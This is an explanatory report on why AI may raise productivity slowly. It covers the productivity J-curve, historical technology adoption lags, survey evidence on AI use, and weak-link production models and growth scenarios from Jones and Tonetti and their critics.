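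Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. When David wrote in January 2000, output per hour was growing by about 2% a year, compared with 0.83% from 1988 to 1996. Many economists suspected the boom was temporary. The faster growth did not last. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson puts average US productivity growth over the decade before 2025 at 1.4% a year.

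### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also invests in training, new procedures and custom software, but national statistics often record the cost of this investment without the asset it creates. In the model of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), *The Productivity J-Curve*, measured productivity growth is too low while firms build up these assets and too high when the assets start to raise output. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

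For example, suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each settle 100 claims a year. In years 1 and 2, it takes ten of them off claims to redesign the work around AI. In year 3, those ten return to claims, and all 100 employees settle 120 claims each.

| Year | Employees on claims | Claims settled | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
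| 1 | 90 | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 12,000 | 120 | 115 |

Measured productivity is the number of claims settled divided by all 100 employees, so it falls by a tenth in year 1. The corrected figure also counts the redesign as output. The ten employees working on the redesign could have settled 1,000 claims a year, so their work is counted as worth that many claims and total output stays at 10,000.

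By year 3 the insurer owns a new way of working that cost the equivalent of 2,000 claims. Suppose that using it costs a fifth of its value each year in wear and interest, as a machine might. The insurer's inputs are then worth 10,000 + 400 = 10,400 claims at the old rate, and

12,000 / 10,400 ≈ 1.15.

From year 2 to year 3, measured productivity leaps by a third, while corrected productivity rises by 15%.

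The correction assumes that the redesign was worth what it cost. If the new procedures had failed, the insurer would have wasted two years of work by ten people, and the measured fall in productivity would have been real. This makes the J-curve hard for optimists to use as evidence, because firms building something valuable and firms wasting their money can look alike at first. Share prices offer some evidence for telling them apart. David notes research in which investors valued companies that used computers heavily at well above the worth of their buildings and equipment, as if these companies owned something that the accounts left out, although investors can be wrong, especially during a technology boom.

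Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software were counted. Even if that whole gap had opened in the thirty years after Solow's remark, it would add only about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which had slowed by nearly two points. Hidden investment may therefore explain a substantial part of the slowdown, but not most of it.

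Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes the J-curve as an error in measuring productivity. If the J-curve explains weak figures for AI, firms are already producing something of value that the statistics don't count. The delay before 1919 was real because many factories had not been rebuilt, and better statistics would not have shown more output.

It is also hard to tell where on the curve an economy stands. Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, and argued that the country was moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase". Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks that AI may still be on the falling part of the curve. One year of strong growth cannot settle this, because productivity also moves with the business cycle, a difficulty economists also faced in 2000.

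### Software delivered over existing networks

Old offices need not slow the adoption of AI nearly as much as old factories slowed the adoption of electricity. A company can subscribe to an AI model and use it from the computers it already owns, without writing off a building or waiting for a utility to run a line to its street. AI companies need data centres and a great deal of electricity, but one data centre can serve customers in many places.

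Firms' existing software is the equivalent of the old line shafts. An insurer that keeps its customer records in a thirty-year-old database may use AI to draft letters while an employee still copies figures from one screen to another. Replacing the database could take years, and the insurer, like the owner of an old steam mill, has a reason to keep a system it has already paid for.

The need to redesign work carries over most fully to AI. An insurer that gives its claims handlers a drafting tool and changes nothing else is in much the same position as the mill at Taftville. Reorganising an office should still be quicker than rebuilding a factory. A manager can try a new procedure with one team for a month and drop it if it fails, whereas a bad factory layout is expensive to undo. This is a reason to expect a shorter lag for AI in office work, but not to expect no lag at all. The comparison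 with factories is closer where AI has to work through physical equipment.

Later adopters may also catch up quickly. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, well after American utilities had developed large regional networks, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright's explanation is that a country adopting a mature technology can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Companies could catch up in the same way. Once one insurer has worked out how to run a claims department around AI, a software firm can sell the whole arrangement to its competitors. However, Britain did not match America's productivity growth by copying its technology, and a company that buys a rival's system may still lack the staff or managers to use it well.

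A slow start is poor evidence that the later stages will be slow. A forecast in 1915 that extrapolated from the previous decades of weak productivity growth would have missed the surge that began in 1919. It is also a mistake to assume that a surge must come. David and Wright think the history of electricity shows only that it was too early in the 1990s to be disappointed in computers. It could not show when computers' effects would arrive or how large they would be. Annual growth in output per hour then rose by a little over one percentage point, but the increase faded.

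## How long technologies take to spread, and how fast AI is spreading

Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, but two cases are too few to show how typical such delays are. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country, averaged 45 years.

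Later estimates are similar. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added electric cars, solar and wind power, and mobile networks, and found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies, also in 139 countries. The three results are not independent, because all rely on the same historical dataset and the 2026 paper largely reused the 2017 paper's method.

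Generative AI spread across borders far faster than earlier technologies. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI tools at launch, but about 25% a month later.

### Reading a lag off a curve

To estimate the year in which each country first used a technology, the economists looked at how much of it the country used each year, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the number of its computers. In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows down, so a country whose use is still climbing steeply probably started recently.

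After allowing for national income and a long-run trend, the equation in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 version of the paper amounts to

log(use) = a + b × log(t − T),

where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. The number b is the same for every country, while a varies. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

Suppose that b is 1 and that the technology dates from 1880. Between 1940 and 1950, use rises by a quarter in one country and doubles in another. For the first country,

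(1950 − T) / (1940 − T) = 1.25, so T = 1900,

and for the second,

(1950 − T) / (1940 − T) = 2, so T = 1930.

Their lags are 20 and 50 years. The second country would be the later adopter even if it used ten times as much of the technology, because the level of use affects only *a*. Comin and Mestieri use that level to estimate a separate quantity, the intensity of use, which is how heavily a country uses a technology after adopting it.

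The method needs data from the early years of adoption, when the curve bends most, and many countries lack it. Wars can also distort the curve. The model fits Japanese shipping badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of Japan's merchant fleet. The economists discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that put adoption well before invention. Comin and Hobijn kept about 65% of their country-technology pairs, and Fink and colleagues kept 57%. For 2G mobile networks, Fink and colleagues kept only 23 of 110 countries.

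The assumption that every country's curve has the same shape held up better. When Comin and Mestieri let the shape vary, in 94% of cases they could not reject a common shape.

"First use" is also a loose term. Comin and Hobijn date electricity from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened in New York, yet they estimate a lag of about 20 years for the United States. That estimate reflects the start of substantial use more than the arrival of the first customer.

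### What the averages leave out

The table gives estimated lags in years. The first three lag columns are averages across countries. The last is for the United States alone and comes from Comin and Hobijn's 2008 version.

| Technology (year of invention) | Comin and Hobijn | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (1882) | 57 | 47 | 49 | 20 |
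| Cars (1885) | 46 | 36 | 39 | 15 |
| Personal computers (1973) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Mobile phones (1973) | 15 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Internet (1983) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4G networks (2009) | – | – | 2 | – |

The averages include many poor countries, which usually adopted new technologies late. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, adopted steamships 24 years later than average, while the United States adopted them 93 years earlier than average. An average of 45 years is therefore an unreliable guide to how long AI will take to reach offices in the United States.

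Adoption lags have also become much shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented, and that lags shrank at almost the same pace before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues describe a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure looks too high, because the only technologies in their sample from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of seven and two years.

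We can extend Fink and colleagues' worldwide trend line to a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The line starts from 1820, so the predicted lag is

exp(4.350 − 0.0111 × 202) ≈ 8 years.

Even this is probably too long for software. The same line predicts almost 13 years for the internet, which took about six.

The shortest lags, however, partly reflect a change in what the economists measured. For computers, they counted machines. The two-year lag for 4G is a lag in access, because Fink and colleagues counted the people living within reach of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone that could use it.

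None of these figures measures the time until productivity rises. The estimate for personal computers dates American adoption to about 1981, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the late 1990s.

Early arrival also doesn't ensure heavy use. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how long they took to adopt technologies but widened in how intensively they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones. In their model, this difference in intensity explains why the income gap grew during the twentieth century even though technologies were reaching poor countries sooner.

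### How many people and firms use AI

Economists cannot yet estimate an adoption lag for AI chatbots in the same way. Comin and Hobijn used only series with more than ten annual observations, and ChatGPT had been available for only four years in November 2026. The evidence so far consists mostly of surveys and companies' own user counts.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives the company's total weekly users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) brings together surveys of individuals and executives. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers US employees. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey of working-age Americans, and the writer Dror Poleg summarises its recent results. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the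 Census Bureau's figure for businesses, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers companies' profits.

| What the figure counts | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People worldwide who use OpenAI's products in a week | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | OpenAI |
| People in the US who use generative AI | 62% (May 2026) | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Users of generative AI in the US who use it every day | About 25% (2026) | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
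| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% (third quarter of 2026) | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% (third quarter of 2026) | Gallup |
| Employed US adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | Nearly 40% (second quarter of 2026) | Poleg |
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% (reported December 2026) | Census Bureau |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% (August 2026) | McKinsey |

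A weekly user may be someone who asks for one recipe or a programmer who works with AI all day. Gallup's 53% includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year, which is why it is higher than the share who used it in the past week. People may also forget about AI built into other software, such as autocomplete, so surveys can miss some use. Survey results also differ on the direction of change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that use at work kept rising in Gallup's survey and in one by Bick and colleagues, but fell in a third by Hartley and colleagues.

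Some workers use AI in most occupations, but majority use is less common. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which tasks they used AI for. In 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers used it. But in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks did at least half of workers use it, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the study. Use also varied widely among people who did similar work. Measures of how suitable a job is for AI explained only about half of the variation between workers.

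Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from an August 2024 survey that generative AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Late that year they put the share at 1 to 5%. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that the share has continued to rise, along with the time workers say they save. Poleg describes both increases as slow. Workers estimate the time saved themselves, and some of it may not lead to more output if they spend it on longer breaks.

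Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey. Allwork.Space's *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (2026) describes a survey of senior executives in which 78% of US firms used at least one AI technology, as did 71% of British, 65% of German and 59% of Australian firms. The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

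Executives do not expect many more firms to take up AI soon. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, across seven countries, the share of firms that expected to start using AI within three years exceeded the share that expected to stop by only 4 percentage points. In most of these countries, fewer firms expected to be using generative AI in three years than were using it at the time. These forecasts come from executives who mostly use AI little themselves, and do not cover how much more existing users will do with it.

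### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, a number that took Instagram and Netflix years longer. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI's development.)

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared adoption more carefully in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, using a representative survey and counting from the first mass-market product of each kind. Two years after ChatGPT's release, around 40% of US adults used generative AI, while 20% had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model. Overall, generative AI had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet, but at work it had spread about as fast as the personal computer.

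Arvind Narayanan called the paper a "hype case study". According to Fortune (2024), he pointed out that the 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month. In a passage quoted in *AI is not normal technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor also objected that the comparison with computers leaves out hours of use and the high price of a computer. They wrote that, depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer.

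Narayanan and Kapoor summed up their position as "deployment is not diffusion" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A developer can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model in a day, but its diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They think comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of other apps is especially misleading. Instagram was of little use to people until their friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged for a subscription. Threads, a social media app, also grew extremely fast at first and then disappointed. In any case, two months is too short for people to change how they work.

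They are right that the number of users is a poor measure of impact. Their point about price is less convincing as an argument that AI has spread slowly. A free product attracts more casual users, so a given number of users means less. But without a large upfront cost, many people who could not have afforded a computer in the 1980s can use a chatbot today.

Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 they noted that ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its first two months, and concluded that growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. Growth then picked up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and the company's total was 1.2 billion in September 2026. Occasional users are also less typical now, since nearly 90% of US users say they use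 generative AI every week.

A slump in business use seems to have ended too. In late 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census Bureau data that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%. The share had fallen sharply at firms with more than 250 employees. By March 2026 about 17% of businesses used AI, and by December about a quarter did. These later figures count small and large firms equally, so they don't measure how far use has recovered among employees of large firms.

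Their point about intensity has held up better. Only about a quarter of US users use generative AI every day, or roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% of individuals.

By this measure, only a minority of people use AI daily four years after ChatGPT's release. However, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* concludes from limited evidence that individuals probably use language models much more intensely than they did before. An average can also hide a small group of very heavy users.

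Hours of use may become a worse measure of AI adoption as agents improve. If a programmer spends ten minutes describing a task and an agent then works on it all afternoon, a survey of the programmer's time would record only the ten minutes. Future surveys will need to measure the work AI completes as well as the time people spend with it.

### Quick access, slow reorganisation

AI developers reached so many people so quickly partly because computers and the internet were already in place, as one researcher told the Harvard Gazette (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has removed one cause of delay, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They suggest that it feels much faster because people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it. Given the growth in users since they wrote, "slightly" now seems an underestimate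 for the early stages of diffusion, when people first try a product and begin to use it regularly, but it may still be right for the later stages.

Equal access to AI has not led to equal use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Part of the gap arises because these places have different kinds of workers and firms. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. This suggests that managers can make a large difference to adoption even when every employee has access to the same chatbot, though encouragement may not be the cause, since well-run firms may both encourage AI and have more use for it.

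The most detailed evidence on what happens after adoption comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links large surveys about chatbots to official records of earnings and hours, then compares changes in outcomes for adopters with changes for others (a difference-in-differences method). In the occupations most exposed to AI, most employers had launched chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet the estimates rule out effects larger than 2% on either earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

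Danish employers had nevertheless reorganised tasks and added new ones, such as generating content with AI. These changes might be an early stage of a larger reorganisation, or most workplaces might change no further. Earnings and hours are also imperfect signs of productivity, since an employer could get more output from the same staff without paying them more.

*AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of 15 to 30% in field experiments, where people use AI in their actual jobs. However, traditional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even when individual employees became more productive. Open-source programmers adapted more, spending less time managing projects and more time writing code, perhaps because they did not need a company's permission.

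In the survey that Allwork.Space describes, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on their firms' productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. McKinsey's survey is more encouraging, with 37% of companies seeing some effect on profit, but its respondents come mainly from large corporations, and the share has not risen since the previous survey.

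AI has therefore cut the wait for access to almost nothing, and people have started using it sooner than they did earlier technologies. No one has yet shown whether it has also shortened the time organisations need to rebuild their work around a new tool. Finding almost no effect so far does not settle the question, because a study of the first two years of electric motors in factories would also have found almost none.

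## Weak links: why partial automation may change output little

Even if every firm adopted an AI tool on the day it came out and reorganised its work perfectly, national output might barely rise. A household with a flooded kitchen needs a decision from its insurer and then a builder. If local builders can repair only ten kitchens a week, repairs won't go any faster than that, even if AI makes the insurer's decisions free and instant.

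The builders' work is a weak link, meaning that other tasks cannot replace it and poor performance in it holds down total output. Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, who sees the same pattern in computing. Today's desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has not risen by the same factor.

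A single job can also contain weak links. In the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called in 2016 for an end to training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

### A production function with constant elasticity

To work out how much one improvement adds to output, we need to specify how easily tasks can stand in for each other. A common choice is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

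Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output, n is the number of tasks, Y₁ is the amount of task 1 done, and α₁ is a fixed weight for how much that task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap one task for another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The symbol ρ is only shorthand.

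When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is a potential weak link. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and the function becomes

Y = 1 / (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + … + αₙ/Yₙ).

Suppose there are only two tasks, deciding claims and repairing kitchens, each with a weight of one half and each starting at 1 unit. Output is then 1. If AI decides ten times as many claims, output rises to

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.82.

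Deciding a thousand times as many claims raises output only to about 1.998. It can never exceed 2 unless somebody repairs more kitchens.

### What an unlimited task adds

In a competitive market, each task earns what its last unit adds to output. Task 1's share of total income is then

s₁ = α₁Y₁^ρ / Y^ρ, so α₁Y₁^ρ = s₁Y^ρ.

Now suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of some group of tasks that together earn a share s of income. Because ρ is negative, their terms in the production function fall to zero. The other tasks have not changed, and their terms still add up to (1 − s)Y^ρ. The new level of output, Y′, therefore satisfies

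Y′^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ,

and raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Unlimited amounts of a task with a 2% share add about 2% to output. Unlimited amounts of a task with a 50% share double output, and with a 90% share they raise it tenfold. The table gives new output as a multiple of old output for several values of σ.

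| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would make the country roughly 2% richer at σ = 0.5, and less than 1% richer at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of workers' pay and therefore a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, this would raise output by a little under a fifth. The article that Conversable Economist describes gives a 19% gain for a larger group of tasks, covering half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same gain for those tasks at σ = 0.2.

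A 19% gain is small for unlimited cognitive work, but it would be large if it came quickly. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the 2% a year at which American incomes have grown since 1870.

### Slow at first, steep at the end

Each step of automation adds more to output when fewer weak links remain. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that AI makes output unlimited in another tenth of the economy every four years, measured by initial share of income, and that every firm adopts each new system immediately.

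| Year | Share of the economy made unlimited | Output | Annual growth over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | – |
| 4 | 10% | 1.1 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 2.0 | 4.7% |
| 32 | 80% | 5.0 | 10.7% |
| 36 | 90% | 10.0 | 18.9% |

AI's capability advances at a constant pace, but output grows faster and faster, without any single large jump. Output doubles in the last four years. That doubling would have taken 26 years at the pace of the first four years, and about seven at the pace of the four years just before it.

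Growth speeds up because income moves to whatever is still scarce. By year 32 only two tenths of the original economy are scarce, and they earn all the income. The next tenth that AI takes over is therefore worth half of GDP, although it was worth only a tenth at the start. The formula thus answers the common objection that income shares shift as automation proceeds, but a forecaster who multiplies today's shares by today's AI abilities will miss that shift. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones likewise argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, though harm may come sooner, since damage to one link can be very costly.

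### Evidence that tasks are hard to substitute

These results depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. The average elasticity in a review of many such studies is 0.3, while two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower than these estimates, because some of the substitution happens when firms hand whole tasks to machines, which their model counts separately as automation.

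They find further support in spending on computing. Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Meanwhile computers spread everywhere, and a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, firms would have responded to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that its share of income rose.

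The falling share is good evidence that computing has been a poor substitute for other things, but weaker evidence about AI. Most of those computers needed a person to direct them, whereas an AI agent might take over tasks that computers could not do at all. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines' share of income rises when they take over new tasks and falls when they get better at old ones. AI's share could therefore grow even if σ is well below 1.

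### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same production function to explain past growth. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. A firm that switches from a worker to a machine at the moment their costs become equal gains nothing that day. It gains afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They write this as

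growth in total factor productivity = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − workers' improvement).

The baseline covers workers' own improvement and everything else that raises productivity. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, their estimates come to roughly

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% a year.

On this account, nearly all productivity growth came from machines getting better at tasks that people had once done. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened, even though existing machines would have kept improving. Improving the machines for a fixed set of tasks raises output only up to a limit, just as unlimited software would.

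To obtain these numbers, the economists needed to know what share of tasks firms had automated, which no statistical agency records. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. The automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, so firms automated the remaining tasks at an average rate of

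ln(0.67 / 0.19) / 73 ≈ 1.7% a year.

The results are sensitive to this estimate. If the true rate were half as high, the lower limit on machines' advantage over workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The January draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls its use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. The share of growth Jones and Tonetti credit to automation has also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, puts it at around half.

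### Two scenarios for AI

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of each year's output funds research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They simulate this loop under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines across the economy keep improving as fast as they have in private business generally. In the second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

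Jones's slides from May 2026 give the newest results. In the first scenario, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to about 3% in the second half of this century. Incomes are 4% above the old trend in 2040 and 15% above in 2060. In the second scenario, growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040. The simulation starts in 2020, so its early years already differ from what happened.

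The March paper includes a warning that all these numbers may change, and they have changed twice this year. The January values for σ come from Jones and Tonetti's slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The value of 0.2 for the latest version of the model comes from a critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

| Version | σ | Income above trend in 2040, first scenario | Income above trend in 2060, first scenario | Growth in 2040, second scenario |
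|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 0.2 | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The first scenario's results barely change, even though σ falls by more than half. A lower σ makes weak links more damaging, but the economists also refit the model to past growth for each value of σ, which offsets much of the change. The choice of scenario affects the results far more than which of these values of σ is used.

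Each scenario can end in three ways: machines eventually do every task, people always keep a small fraction of tasks (3% in the March version), or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first scenario, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of growth data which one we were on. In the second, income in the March version becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model has no limits on land or energy, so it stops being usable once income becomes infinite.

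Even growth that eventually explodes can take a long time to do so. The January slides illustrate this with a quantity X whose growth rate is

g × X^(Φ−1),

where g is the growth rate at the start, X begins at 1, and Φ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates and X becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years. With the values used then, Φ = 1.4 and g = 1.4%, this takes

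1 / (0.4 × 0.014) ≈ 179 years.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that such results differ greatly from the expectations of AI researchers and chief executives, who foresee large effects on growth within decades or even years. Coey thinks economists disagree with them mainly because economists see weak links as a serious constraint.

### Workers freed for other tasks

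The formula for unlimited tasks leaves out one source of growth. It holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if the claims handlers whom AI replaced simply went home. Suppose instead that all the labour and capital AI frees is just as useful in the remaining tasks. Those tasks then expand by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the total gain becomes

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5, making half the economy unlimited now quadruples output instead of doubling it. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the output gain rises from 19% to 78%.

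The true gain probably lies between the two figures, because former claims handlers cannot rewire houses right away, but some could learn to within a few years. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers concentrate on the tasks that remain, so weak links limit output less in their full model than in their one-off examples of unlimited software and cognitive work.

### Redesigned production

A firm can also change which tasks it needs. For example, an insurer that can decide claims instantly but has too few builders might have AI guide customers through small repairs by video. If firms often find such ways around a scarce task, σ will be higher in the long run than just after AI arrives. With unlimited cognitive work, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase the output gain from 50% to almost 240%.

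Jones and Tonetti treat a redesign as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Under this treatment, machines can take over a task without a change in σ. The treatment does not cover tasks that disappear, such as maintaining overhead shafts, which ended when factories put a motor on every machine. New technology can also create necessary tasks, and when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, each new one is another possible weak link.

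Historical estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, are mostly below 1, even though firms were constantly redesigning production during the decades they cover. This is evidence against σ rising to 1 or more across the whole economy. But no machine in those decades could do cognitive work in general cheaply, so firms had less reason to redesign production to rely less on scarce human work.

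Investment may also go to the weak links. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. In its model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put extra capital into those with little data, and automation keeps advancing. This result is theoretical, and some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of builders, can last for years even when they attract a great deal of money.

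### Firms that start with AI

A new insurer run almost entirely by AI would have no old procedures to redesign, and it could skip the meetings, handovers and approvals that exist because people need them. Customers could also switch to it from older insurers. This weakens the weak-links argument in one respect, because firms are close substitutes from a customer's point of view even if the tasks within them are hard to substitute for one another.

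Suppose an ordinary insurer pays $70 of every $100 in premiums to repair firms and spends the other $30 on its own staff and offices. An AI-only rival that does the office work for almost nothing could charge just over $70 for the same coverage. If it takes the whole market within two years, claims departments everywhere close, a drastic change for that industry and its employees. Customers save nearly 30%, but the builders still repair ten kitchens a week.

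AI-only firms could therefore cause an impact discontinuity in one industry while total output stays close to its trend. To transform total output, they would also have to do the building work or provide a substitute that households would accept.

### Whether the past pace will hold

Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The two disagree mostly about robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on, because general learning systems can transfer what they learn from one task to another. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much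 of this transfer.

The data end too early to rule out a break with the past, but the evidence for robots by 2030 is much weaker than the evidence for faster progress in software. Bayesian Investor extends METR's time-horizon trend to physical work, although METR measured it mostly on software tasks. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a robot-car race in 2005.

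Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. This is nearly right in Jones and Tonetti's model, because an economy whose machines can do every task can keep growing by building more machines. But Bayesian Investor expects energy to become one of the new limits. If machines cannot quickly produce more energy, the same formula applies with energy in place of labour.

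Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a much faster result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research is automated no faster than the rest of the economy. Much of the gap between six years and several decades may therefore depend on whether AI can take over research well ahead of other work, and whether that research would help to automate physical tasks.

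Jones believes that even with a slow start, AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

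## What could slow AI's impact: permission, reorganisation, knowledge and physical limits

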